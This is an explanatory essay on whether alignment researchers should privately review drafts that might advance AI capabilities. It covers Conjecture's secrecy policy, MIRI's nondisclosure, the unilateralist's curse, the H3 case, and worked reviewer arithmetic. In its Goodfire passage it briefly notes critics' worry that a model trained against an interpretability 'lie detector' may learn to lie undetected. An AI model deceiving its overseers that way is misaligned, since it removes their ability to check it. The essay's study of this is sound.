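# Private review of possible AI capabilities insights before posting them on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

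## What the advice says and where it came from

In AI alignment research, private review means showing an unpublished idea in confidence to a few experienced people and asking them whether it should be published online. It is for ideas that might help someone build more powerful AI systems, not only safer ones. Writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where much alignment research appears, have recommended versions of it for years.

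An independent researcher with no supervisor might have a draft ready to post about a new way to train small language models. She wanted to make the models easier to inspect, and her change to the training procedure did that. It might help people notice when a model is pursuing the wrong goal. But it also makes training much cheaper, which would certainly help anyone who wants a stronger model.

The usual advice to an author with a possible capabilities insight is to hold the draft back and show it first to a few trusted, experienced alignment researchers. People who gave this advice meant different things by it. In the mildest version, the author asks only when she is unsure and then decides for herself, so an overconfident author would post without review. A more cautious version makes narrow circulation the normal first step, however sure she feels, and treats wider release as a separate,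 later decision. In the strictest version, the idea is never made public, so the reviewer judges only who else may be told.

### The terms

LessWrong is a general discussion site that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on rationality and AI. Only approved members can post on the Alignment Forum, and their posts there also appear on LessWrong. Anyone can read either site. Conjecture, an alignment company that published its internal secrecy policy in July 2022, tells its staff to assume that anything they put on the forums can never be made secret again.

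A capabilities insight is an idea, result or technique that would help someone build more powerful AI systems, whether or not it also helps make them safe. Conjecture's examples include code, techniques and theories that make neural networks train faster. They also include letting outsiders know that the company uses, or is merely interested in, an already published speed-up, which reveals only that somebody serious thinks the technique is worth having. When safety research unintentionally helps capabilities work, forum users call that a capabilities externality.

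"Infohazard" is short for "information hazard", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2011 for the risk that true information, by spreading or possibly spreading, will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Information Hazards*, the forums' shared reference page, reproduces his definition and a table of more than thirty subtypes. One of them, the attention hazard, fits Conjecture's less obvious examples well. Forum writers mostly use "infohazard" for the information itself rather than the risk, and in debates about publishing they usually mean information that speeds up AI capabilities.

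*Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* (Yudkowsky, 2022) objected to that usage. Suppose there were a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials. Knowing it wouldn't harm the average person and might even benefit them, but society would much prefer that nobody knew. Yudkowsky wanted to keep "infohazard" for the stranger case of information that a person would rather not hear, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. For information like the nuclear example, he first favoured "sociohazard", then changed it in two later edits, first to "outfohazard" and then to "exfohazard". The new word only partly caught on. One reply under the post defended the older, broader sense of "infohazard", which people in biodefence still used. Two weeks later, Conjecture noted that "infohazard" had both meanings but kept using it.

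The distinction between the terms matters in practice, because private review would make no sense for information that harms whoever reads it. Review makes sense for an exfohazard such as a training trick because learning the trick doesn't harm the reviewer. The danger is that the trick could spread further, so the author needs reviewers who are discreet as well as good judges.

### How the advice developed

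Alignment researchers already had a habit of something like private review. They often draft in Google Docs, share the link with colleagues for comments, and post the result later or not at all. A draft could circulate well beyond the writer's own organization this way. The acknowledgements of Conjecture's policy, for example, list eight commenters from outside the company, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. But sharing a draft like this depends on already knowing such people, so independent researchers often can't do it.

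*HLAI 2018 Field Report* (2018) is a safety researcher's account of a conference on human-level AI in Prague in August 2018. After attendees learned that the writer was "a safety guy", one of them told the writer that he had an idea he thought would move AI in a dangerous direction, and that he didn't know whether to publish it, keep it secret or do something else. The writer told him to contact the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and came away with the impression that even researchers who notice the danger in their own work have no standard way to deal with it.

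*HLAI 2018 Field Report* proposed a "sink" for dangerous AI research, meaning a team with a reputation for responsibility that would design a process for handling such research, publicise it and keep demonstrating that it worked. The suggested hosts were MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A commenter asked what would happen after a university researcher contacted the team with a dangerous idea. The writer didn't know, but said the researcher might publish with some details left out, or the idea might be kept secret or destroyed. The writer thought much of the value would lie in having somebody to talk to. Neither proposed host seems available now, since the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024 and MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research that same year.

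MIRI's own answer came three months after Prague and dealt with its own ideas. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. AI researchers routinely posted their papers online at the time, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful if only because others could learn from its consequences.

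Two of the reasons Soares gave bear directly on private review. One is that it is hard to tell in advance what an alignment insight will make possible. He compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound on every number in a calculation, which makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't speed up the computation. Probability theory can't classify pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. If alignment theory turns out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible, but if it turns out to be like probability theory, wide release might do harm. It could take years to find out which kind it is. Soares concluded that releases should wait, possibly for a very long time.

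The other reason was psychological. MIRI's researchers knew that their ideas might advance AI capabilities, and they tended to avoid lines of thought whose consequences they had not yet worked out. At closed retreats, where everyone understood that the discussions would stay private, researchers reported that they could think more freely. Under the policy, they no longer had to weigh the risk of an idea before telling a colleague, only before making it public. The evidence for these benefits is self-reports from people who had an interest in the arrangement, and MIRI offered no measurements. Still, the policy is an example of the cautious version of the advice in practice, since researchers discussed ideas freely in a small group and decided later whether to share them more widely.

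Soares also expected the policy to make it harder for the institute to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism from outside, and he thought it would suffer most of these effects in full. MIRI kept the option of sharing a finding with chosen groups, such as other closed safety teams, and invited outsiders working on the same problems to get in touch, but it did not set up a service for strangers with worrying ideas.

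In September 2020, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called for rules that would cover everybody, in a post that *Information Hazards* lists as "Needed: AI infohazard policy". The case for a shared policy was that individual researchers shouldn't each have to work out which results to publish, whom to ask, and what to do with a result that ought to stay private. Organisations might have internal rules on this, but they weren't comparing them in public.

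The discussion that followed gave a reason to ask when unsure. If several well-meaning people can each release a harmful idea alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If authors consult senior colleagues before deciding, the outcome depends on the organisation with the laxest standards rather than the individual with the laxest standards. This is an improvement, but the organisations still have to coordinate with each other, and it doesn't help someone who belongs to none of them.

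In the same discussion, a commenter made the proposal that would have suited our independent researcher best. It was for a web page of resources on AI infohazards, including a list of trusted people with a standing offer to give feedback in confidence. The commenter thought it feasible and uncontroversial. A more ambitious idea was to involve the wider machine-learning community in drafting any guidelines. This met with basic disagreement because some alignment researchers wanted to withhold information from that community.

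Yudkowsky's complaint about terminology appeared on July 15, 2022. On July 27, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, published *Principles of Privacy for Alignment Research*, best known for the claim that by default nobody cares about a new idea. Conjecture's policy, which covers only the company's own work, followed on July 29. It classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only individuals on a written list may know about a secret project, and only members of agreed groups may know about a private one. New work that could conceivably lead to capabilities progress should start out secret. To move a project from private to public, the team must consult trusted people outside the company and persuade most of them.

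In 2023 the debate turned to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Soares's old worry applied here, since a person who understands a network better may also be able to improve it. One proposal was for a network of researchers across organisations who would commit not to use their understanding to advance capabilities and would share freely with each other. The work would be closed to outsiders only once it began to succeed, on the grounds that interpretability was probably not yet close to insights that would matter much for capabilities, that the field needed to grow, and that secrecy would slow its growth. Other writers preferred differential publishing, which means choosing how widely to release a piece of work by weighing its help to alignment against its help to capabilities. In April 2023 they advised researchers in doubt to ask someone more senior.

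By May 2024 the strictest version of the advice had advocates on LessWrong too. They argued that nearly any idea about AI helps capabilities more than alignment, so such ideas should be shared only among trusted alignment researchers. They conceded that no infrastructure existed for sharing ideas privately, and recommended that people keep their ideas to themselves. Anyone who found that too hard, they said, should stop thinking about AI and do something else.

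### Whether anyone published a list of readers

Apparently nobody ever did. The nearest thing is the passage on trusted outsiders in Conjecture's policy, which lists Yudkowsky, Christiano, Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, as examples. According to a note that remains beside their names, the company is still approaching people and will add them once they confirm. All four had commented on the policy before it came out, so they presumably knew what Conjecture had in mind, but there is no sign in the post that any of them accepted. Even a confirmed list would have been for Conjecture's staff, so an outsider who had found a training trick could not have assumed that she could consult the people on it.

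People kept looking for something like this. *Information Hazards* collects posts on the subject, including one from September 2022 on private sharing and coordination of alignment research, which drew thirteen comments. In November 2022 someone asked what the current best infohazard policy for AGI safety research was, and got two comments. In October 2024 another user asked how to find others who had come across the same potential infohazard without revealing it to the public. Comment counts are a poor measure of need, and someone may well have answered by private message. Still, it would be odd to ask these questions in public if there were a known list or address.

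The forums' reference page, *Information Hazards* (2012), did not fill the gap either. Its edit history begins in June 2012, shows two substantial revisions in 2020 and ends on 6 February 2024 with a change of a few characters, so the text available in 2025 and 2026 dated from early 2024 or before. The page defines the term, reproduces Bostrom's table and links to old posts. It warns that some information may be truly dangerous and that too much control over information is also dangerous, and it asks people to use the tag to discuss hazards, not to post them. It gives no procedure and no list of readers, so someone who consulted it in August 2026 would not have learned whom to write to.

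In July 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposed a much more formal scheme, in which a committee would review every decision to restrict a piece of alignment research. The committee would have at least three members: the study's principal investigator, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. Where the knowledge is proprietary, companies and institutes could replace the outside expert with an internal safety team, but the more significant claims would still need a named outside reviewer. The members would sign a public log under their own names. If someone contested the restriction, a new committee would review it, with at least half of its members new to the case.

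Authors on the forums seek review because publishing might be a mistake, while the committee proposal requires it mainly because withholding might be. Without review, researchers could use "infohazard" as a respectable excuse for leaving out whatever they would rather not show. The proposal also assumes that a study has some institutional backing. An independent researcher would have to recruit the committee herself, so she would still need to find people willing to read her draft.

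## Deciding whether an idea needs a private review

Before the independent researcher with the cheaper training procedure looks for private reviewers, she has to decide whether her draft needs them. Most drafts probably don't. She can often tell from the type of work alone, and needs to estimate probabilities only if she is still unsure.

### The type of work

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) ranks interpretability work by how much it could change the way people build models. Foundational insights into how networks function carry the most risk because they can lead to major changes in architecture or training. Probing, which means training a small classifier on a network's internal activity to detect whether some concept is present, carries less risk because the result rarely helps anyone build a better network. Work that only adds evidence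 for an earlier finding, such as a description of one more circuit (a group of components that together do one job), carries very little. The ranking is an intuition that Hobbhahn and Chan didn't test, but it is easy to apply.

They also described three ways for interpretability to help capabilities. First, an attempt to make a network easier to understand might directly make it more capable. They knew of no case of this in 2023, although one design had made a network somewhat more interpretable with almost no loss in performance. Second, a finding might give somebody else the idea for a better model, which is much harder for the author to foresee. Third, interpretability tools can speed up ordinary development, since an engineer who can reliably detect whether a model has learned a concept can test changes to its training faster. Our researcher's procedure would help in the first way, which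 Hobbhahn and Chan had not yet seen happen.

They had noticed that some newcomers become paralysed because they think their first project might be an infohazard. They advised newcomers not to worry too much, because a first project is very unlikely to do much harm, especially if the newcomer has no mentor. This advice applies to most beginners, but not to someone who has measured a large saving in training costs.

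A record of harmless posts shouldn't reassure an author much either. Most findings matter little to alignment or capabilities, and a few matter enormously, so a few publishing decisions have most of the impact. As Hobbhahn and Chan pointed out, publishing five minor results without harm teaches her very little about what will happen when she publishes a major one.

### Conjecture's examples

An author can also compare her draft with the examples in Conjecture's policy. Our researcher's draft clearly describes a new technique for faster training, which is one of the examples, and her code is another if she attaches it. The example of a theory that leads to such techniques is harder to apply because an author may not know what her theory will lead to. Conjecture dealt with this by letting any member of staff ask to start a project in secret and requiring the person in charge of infohazards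 to justify a refusal.

Conjecture included its own interest in published techniques because news of that interest would draw attention to ideas it preferred people to ignore. The amount of attention must depend on who is talking. Other developers learn much less from an unknown blogger's praise for a speed-up than from a company's decision to adopt it. John Wentworth thought that ideas already discussed in public were probably fine to discuss again, unless the writer had a very large following.

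### Whether anyone would notice

Wentworth gave several reasons for thinking that by default nobody cares about a new idea. The median paper gets roughly no citations from anyone but its authors, and most people who cite a paper haven't read all of it. Machine-learning practitioners have good reason to ignore theory. Many ideas sound clever but fail, and even a good one usually takes months of work and further insights to become useful. Practitioners pay attention when they see a striking demonstration that something works, or when the author has a reputation.

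So a theorist who has no wide following and publishes no demonstrations can mostly write in public without worrying. Wentworth made an exception for work that would immediately or directly advance capabilities, which he would not publish and might not show to anyone. Even a few people trying such an idea could be a problem, since one of them might produce a demonstration. He also thought that authors who rely on obscurity have to stay obscure, because people may go back and read their old posts if they become well known.

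The argument doesn't apply to the training procedure, which falls under Wentworth's exception. A graph of the savings would also be a striking demonstration on its own.

Relying on obscurity has weaknesses for theoretical work too. One commenter worried more about the few pioneers who look for the next big idea in obscure places than about the many practitioners who follow trends. For example, if trains were the fastest vehicles and someone trying to build the first rocket lacked heat-resistant tiles, they would search the literature on tiles, however dull, and recognise the right paper when they found it. Wentworth was persuaded that obscurity protects less against such people, because they already know what to look for.

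Another commenter worried about an author who applies the rule many times. Each of her posts looks harmless, so she publishes it. Eventually she sees how the pieces combine into a real capabilities advance and holds back the last one, but by then 95% of the insight is public. Anyone who looks at the published work from the right angle might work out the remaining 5%.

In reply, Wentworth guessed that publishing 95% of the insights needed for something would shorten the average time before an outsider implemented it by perhaps 10%. Publishing all of them would shorten it by perhaps 20% if there was no striking demonstration. He compared the first case to a software library that is 95% complete. Nobody uses it, and someone who needs the same function will probably start from scratch. He had no data for either figure, and the comparison works better for code than for ideas, which people can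 use in part. He did accept that his work was most likely to matter for capabilities in the same cases where it turned out to be useful for alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected the same of interpretability, and thought that its poor record of helping capabilities might only mean that it wasn't yet good enough to help anyone.

An author should judge a draft together with what is already public. If the draft supplies a piece missing from public work, she has more reason to ask for a review than the draft alone would give her.

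### How low to set the bar

The strictest advocates of secrecy argued that researchers should withhold almost any idea about AI. They reasoned that building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more money, are attempting the latter. An idea released to everyone is therefore likely to help those people more. They objected even to posting ideas that would have little impact, since a small impact could still be harmful on balance. They also objected to repeating ideas that were already public, because this would bring them more attention. On this view, a test for which ideas need review is of little use, because hardly any idea would be safe to post.

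Several people disputed that ideas are so useful. They argued that researchers already have more ideas than they can try but don't know which ones work, and that an untested suggestion on a forum does very little to help with that. But one of them said that someone who has found a better way to initialise a network, or another easily applied trick that improves training, should think again before publishing if they have confirmed it in small or medium-sized experiments. Our researcher is in almost exactly this position.

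Another reply was a calculation that assumed more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and that the two groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by less than 10%. If they all stopped publishing instead, and this slowed them down by half, safety would lose 50% of its progress. The calculation also assumed that safety researchers' ideas are no more useful to capabilities than anyone else's. A commenter offered training from human feedback as a counterexample, because it turned OpenAI's text predictors into a product people wanted to use. The person who made the calculation doubted that this was a good example.

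The original argument became milder in the discussion, where commenters learned that it was largely meant to make people consider whether to publish at all, since many seemed to publish by default. Most alignment researchers appear to reject the strict view. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, in which about 70% disagreed that research with some chance of advancing capabilities should not be done. But the question was about doing the research, and someone could reasonably do it without publishing it.

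At the other extreme, a researcher who had worked at Conjecture proposed that nobody should call an idea an infohazard without strong evidence that it meets four conditions. It must advance capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It must also work on real systems at scale, be new to the field, and have no implications for safety. The worry about pioneers applies here too, because the first heat-resistant tile would not have met the condition of working at scale. Four conditions are too many for deciding whether to ask three people about a draft, though they may be reasonable for deciding whether to keep something secret for years.

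Authors who measure what existing models can do have a separate argument for publishing. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, defended releasing test tasks, results and descriptions of what language model agents do well and badly. (These agents use a language model to work through a task step by step.) He also defended releasing small improvements in an agent's design if they were hard to separate from the test results. He argued that developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions, and that governments respond to evidence of dangerous abilities. He also argued that the people advancing AI fastest already have a good sense of what their models can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else.

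Christiano accepted that publication would speed up AI somewhat, but thought that part of the speed-up would be offset later, because making the easy improvements to agents now would leave fewer to make. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would slow it by half a day later, and was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. He also thought the later time was more valuable, because people would be studying more dangerous systems and governments would be paying more attention. Overall, he made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

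He wrote the post at the request of an evaluation team he had helped to start. The team has an obvious interest in the answer, but he was open about this. His argument gives good reason to post an ordinary test result without a review, but much less reason to do the same with a new training procedure, where the speed-up would be the main content.

### How often safety work has helped capabilities

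Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that interpretability research had been a core motivation. Both papers drew on Anthropic's work on induction heads, which are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. Anthropic's researchers argued that this ability explains most of a model's capacity to learn from examples in its prompt.

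The better-known case is H3, a type of network layer that *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) introduced as an alternative to attention. Transformers, the standard design for language models, use attention to compare each word in a text with the others, which takes computation that grows with the square of the text's length. State space models carry a running summary forward instead, so their computation grows almost in proportion to length, but they were worse at language.

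To find out why, Fu and colleagues borrowed two small artificial tasks from the work on induction heads. In one, a model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. A small attention model scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. The other task required remembering several pairs of symbols. The attention model again scored 100%, and the same two state space models scored 86% and 78%. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models were bad at recalling earlier symbols and at comparing symbols across a sequence. They designed H3 to do both, and it scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks.

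The gain carried over to ordinary text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A Transformer with about 125 million parameters scored 20.6, a pure H3 model of similar size scored 21.0, and the better of the two older state space models scored 24.0. A hybrid that kept two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the Transformer. The researchers then trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters, which also had lower perplexity than Transformers of the same size and could generate text 2.4 times as fast.

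In 2023 a forum post called *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. It also pointed to Hyena, a later architecture that built on H3 and drew on the same work. Chan replied that H3 should not change people's minds much. Researchers had credited interpretability for their advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had reached the best models or kept their advantage as models grew. He did not conclude that everything was safe to publish. We learn little from each case because so few advances last, and the first one that does could matter a great deal.

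Another commenter on the case study argued that research aimed narrowly at a model's values should be safer to publish than a broad effort to understand Transformers, such as Anthropic's. The commenter reasoned that a broad search will mostly turn up things that are useful for capabilities, because those are easier to find. One objection is that narrow research can miss problems that nobody has thought of yet.

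Indirect influence is hard to weigh. In a discussion of *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy*, one person said that nobody had used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Another was willing to bet against this because the interpretability pioneer Chris Olah had shaped how a great many people think about deep learning. That influence could well be real, but nobody can measure it, and it doesn't help an author much in deciding about a single post.

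By 2025 some interpretability researchers were advertising better models as an achievement. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answered the charge that the field had produced no improvements. He listed H3 and a related model called BASED, better ways of steering language models from the inside, and an improvement to image models. He also counted the looser analysis behind the methods that let Transformers keep track of word order in very long texts. Potts was defending his field and defined interpretability broadly, so his list probably overstates what the narrower kind of research has contributed. Still, if all interpretability researchers shared the forums' worries, few would have wanted to publish such a list.

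Two surveys describe more such work. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports early success in using a model's attention patterns to design the rewards it receives in training, and calls for a systematic way to turn findings about a model's internals into better training algorithms. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a move from explaining models to designing them, but notes that models built to be interpretable typically still do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. These are mostly research results, and they don't show that interpretability has improved the leading models.

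The company Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it wanted to use interpretability to guide what models learn during training. Some alignment researchers criticised this, mainly because they want to keep interpretability as an independent check on finished models. If developers train a model against a lie detector, it may learn to lie in ways that the detector misses. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defended such research and predicted that the leading companies would make little use of it soon, because changing their training systems would be so much trouble. A commenter thought the change would take a few days. An author whose draft describes a way to detect deception should therefore also consider the risk that developers will train against it, even if the method wouldn't make any model more capable.

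The broadest accusation is about alignment research in general, not just interpretability. *What just happened?*, a 2026 post, argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI over the previous decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result. If so, reviewing individual drafts would probably have prevented little of that progress, since the researchers thought of their work as alignment research.

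### If somebody else would find it anyway

An author can also ask how long her idea would stay unknown if she didn't post it. The usual cautionary example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Christiano recalled that people independently came up with it several times within two months of GPT-3's release. A commenter on alignment researcher Seth Herd's page wrote that Conjecture kept the idea to itself for a month or two while others found it and published. The commenter thought it arrogant for an alignment researcher to assume she had seen something that every capabilities researcher had missed and would keep missing for long.

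AI systems probably weaken that assumption further. *Alignment is not solved* (2026) says that Anthropic's Claude took on more and more of the research work during 2025. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown considered the model better at such research than most human interns. The most concrete evidence comes from Anthropic, which in August 2026 set AI agents to find training methods that would reduce common alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. The best method they found beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The agents were trying to make models safer, but a search for a cheaper training procedure would be similar, and its results would be easy to score.

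If a laboratory's agents would find the procedure within a month, our researcher can delay its discovery by a month at most, so publishing it does less harm. But AI systems also undermine the argument that nobody cares, which assumes that people lack the time to read obscure work and the patience to test it. A commenter told Wentworth in 2022 that his argument did not apply to an AI system, which has time to look at everything. Wentworth thought this was a minor concern, but they were discussing what a future model might learn from its training data. Agents that can read thousands of old posts and run experiments on the promising ones would be more like the pioneers, except that there could be many more of them.

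Because of these two effects, there is less reason than in 2022 to hide a simple improvement that any competent search would find, but more risk in publishing an unusual theoretical idea, even in an obscure post, particularly if an agent could test it with few resources.

### Working out whether a review is worth it

When the quicker tests leave an author unsure, she can compare what a review might prevent with what it would cost. A review is worthwhile if

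chance that it changes the decision × harm avoided > cost of delay + readers' time + expected cost of leaks

The numbers here are invented. Suppose our researcher measures gains and losses in days of an experienced alignment researcher's work. She plans to post unless someone talks her out of it. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the procedure is dangerous, in which case posting it would do as much harm as losing 400 of those days. Her reviewers would recognise a dangerous idea half the time, and she would follow their advice. The review therefore has a 5% chance of preventing the harm, which is worth 5% of 400, or 20 days.

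Against this, three readers spend half a day each, for a total of 1.5 days. Other researchers wait two weeks for a useful interpretability result, which costs them 3 days. There is also a 5% chance that the idea leaks during the review. Since she would otherwise have posted it, a leak only undoes some of the good that the review would have done, so it costs 5% of 20 days, or one day. The total cost is 5.5 days and the benefit is 20, so she should ask. (This assumes that the readers never stop a harmless post, which would have a cost of its own.)

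If the post instead describes one more circuit, the chance of danger might be 0.1% rather than 10%. The benefit of a review then falls to 0.2 days, which is less than the readers' time alone. With the other numbers unchanged, a review becomes worthwhile when the chance of danger reaches about 2.4%, so an author can have good reason to ask for one even if she thinks her idea is very probably harmless.

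The answer also depends on how soon someone else would find the procedure. If a laboratory would find it soon, posting it might do only 40 days of harm. At a 10% chance of danger, the review would then prevent an expected 2 days of harm, less than half the amount needed to justify it. The review would be worthwhile only if she thought the chance of danger was at least about 24%.

The calculation is different for an author who would post the idea only if readers encouraged her to. The readers who recognise half of all dangerous ideas would wrongly approve the other half, for an expected loss of 20 days of research. A leak adds another day, because all of its harm is new if she would otherwise have kept the idea to herself. The readers' time still takes 1.5 days. Since there is a 90% chance that the idea is harmless and other people get to use it, she gains from the review only if a harmless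 post would be worth more than 25 days of research to them.

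## Choosing the readers and how many to ask

The independent researcher with the cheaper training procedure now has to decide who should read her draft and how many people to ask. More readers are more likely to correct one another's mistakes, but each additional reader might pass the idea on.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose she is one of five people who have each found the same harmful procedure. All five mean well and decide separately, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to post. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one of them posts it. If the five voted and followed the majority, the procedure would be posted only if at least three of them were wrong, which has a 0.9% chance.

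Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the unilateralist's curse and gave a simple model of it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each of N people estimates the value of an action and acts if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals the true value V plus a random error. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. If the action is harmful (V is negative), one person wrongly acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of the N does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, one person has a 16% chance of acting wrongly, and the chance that at least one person in a group of four does so is about 50%.

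Nobody in the model is selfish, and people underestimate the action's value as often as they overestimate it, but the outcome depends only on the highest estimate. Auctions have the same problem, called the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, pointed out that everyone else at the auction thinks the winner paid too much.

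One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples is a private disclosure. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which by this account started the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

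The paper recommends that people in this position act alone less often, by enough to cancel the curse. They can pool their information, lower their own estimates of the action's value, or let the group decide, for example by majority vote. A majority vote follows the median opinion, so one very optimistic person can't decide the outcome alone. In a simulation with five people, voting did almost as well as knowing the action's true value.

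Bostrom and colleagues mainly had in mind a vote among the people able to take the action. They worried that such a vote would be skewed, because anyone who had thought the work a bad idea might have stopped before being able to do it. Private review avoids this problem by using outside readers, but their answer doesn't bind the other four discoverers. If each of the five consults her own three readers and follows the majority, each has a 2.8% chance of wrongly posting, and the chance that at least one does is 13%. If all five consult the same three readers, that chance falls to 2.8%. This is a strong argument for a shared list of readers, which the forums never had.

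The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with a veto. An author who posts only if all five of her readers approve gives each of them a veto. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless draft, she will withhold 41% of her harmless drafts. With a majority vote, she would withhold 0.9%.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objected to the whole idea and emphasised the original paper's concession that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Mavericks began much of what people now call progress. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Bostrom and colleagues answered that mavericks' successes may just be more memorable than their failures. They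 also thought that scholars used to be so deferential that an extra push to act alone may have helped, but that modern science rewards originality and needs the push less.

Some forum authors post by default and have good reason to worry about the unilateralist's curse. Others are beginners who are afraid to post anything, and they may need readers mainly to tell them that their drafts are fine.

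### How many readers

Conjecture justified its secrecy policy by calculating how likely a group is to keep its secrets. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would get out. A careful reader is probably more likely than this to keep a single draft secret, because the individual percentages were assumptions about keeping all of a company's secrets.

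The table below combines the risks of leaks and mistaken approval for an idea that really is dangerous. It assumes, again with invented numbers, that each reader has a 10% chance of wrongly approving the idea and a 1% chance of leaking it. It also assumes that the author follows the majority and that a leak does as much harm as a post.

| Readers | Majority wrongly approves | At least one leak | Total, independent judgements | Total, partly shared judgements |
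|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 10.3% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 6.8% | 7.1% | 11.9% |

If readers judge independently, asking three carries about half the risk of asking one. Asking five is no better than asking three, because the added risk of leaks cancels the gain in accuracy, and it takes up two more people's time.

In the last column, the readers don't always judge independently. Half the time, they all make the same judgement, as if they were one person, and the rest of the time they judge independently. Three is still the best number, but going from one reader to three now removes only 1.6 percentage points of risk instead of 5.2, and seven readers are worse than one. If they all made the same judgement more than about 73% of the time, the author would do better to ask just one.

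The best number of readers also depends on other assumptions. If each reader's chance of leaking exceeds about 3.8%, one reader is better than three, and Conjecture's middle figure corresponds to 5%. But a leak to one extra person usually does less harm than a public post, and if it does half as much, five readers is best. Adding readers also helps only if each is right more often than not. If each would recognise a dangerous idea only half the time, a majority of three or seven would do no better, and the extra readers would only increase the risk of a leak.

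An author who settles on three readers can ask two first and go to the third only if they disagree. The verdict is always the same as a majority vote of all three. On the table's assumptions, with independent judgements, the first two agree 82% of the time, so the third never sees the idea in those cases, and the total risk falls from 5.8% to 5.0%. The disadvantage is a longer wait when the first two disagree.

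### Conjecture's rule and its panel

Conjecture requires "a strong majority of approval" from the trusted outsiders, and the agreement of every project member, before a private project can be made public. The policy doesn't define a strong majority, but with four outsiders it would presumably mean at least three. If each outsider has a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, the group would approve a dangerous draft 0.4% of the time and fail to approve a harmless one 5% of the time. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a company that thinks a leak could be catastrophic.

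The requirement that every project member agree is much stricter. In a team of ten, if each member has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that somebody blocks a harmless release. Conjecture's rule for moving a project from secret to private also requires everyone's consent, and a commenter noted that this makes secrecy harder to relax as more people learn the secret. Another commenter, who expected outsiders to be slow, suggested getting them to agree in advance to serve as voters.

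Conjecture probably never appointed a panel from its four candidates, or at least never announced one. The original post on Conjecture's website still listed them as candidates in August 2026. A reworked version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), keeps the approval rule but names nobody.

The company's leaders discussed the policy again that November in *Conjecture* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022). They wrote that it was binding on all employees and that they knew of only one other organisation with a similar policy, adopted privately. They didn't mention any outside reviewers. In 2023 *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published anonymously, complained that only Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, could see all of its projects. It urged the company to show its research plan to a small pool of trusted outside researchers if the plan was too hazardous to publish.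 The critics wanted these researchers to judge the plan's quality, not whether to release it, but they would probably have mentioned a review panel if they had known of one. Conjecture may still have consulted people informally.

### Laboratory employees and readers who think alike

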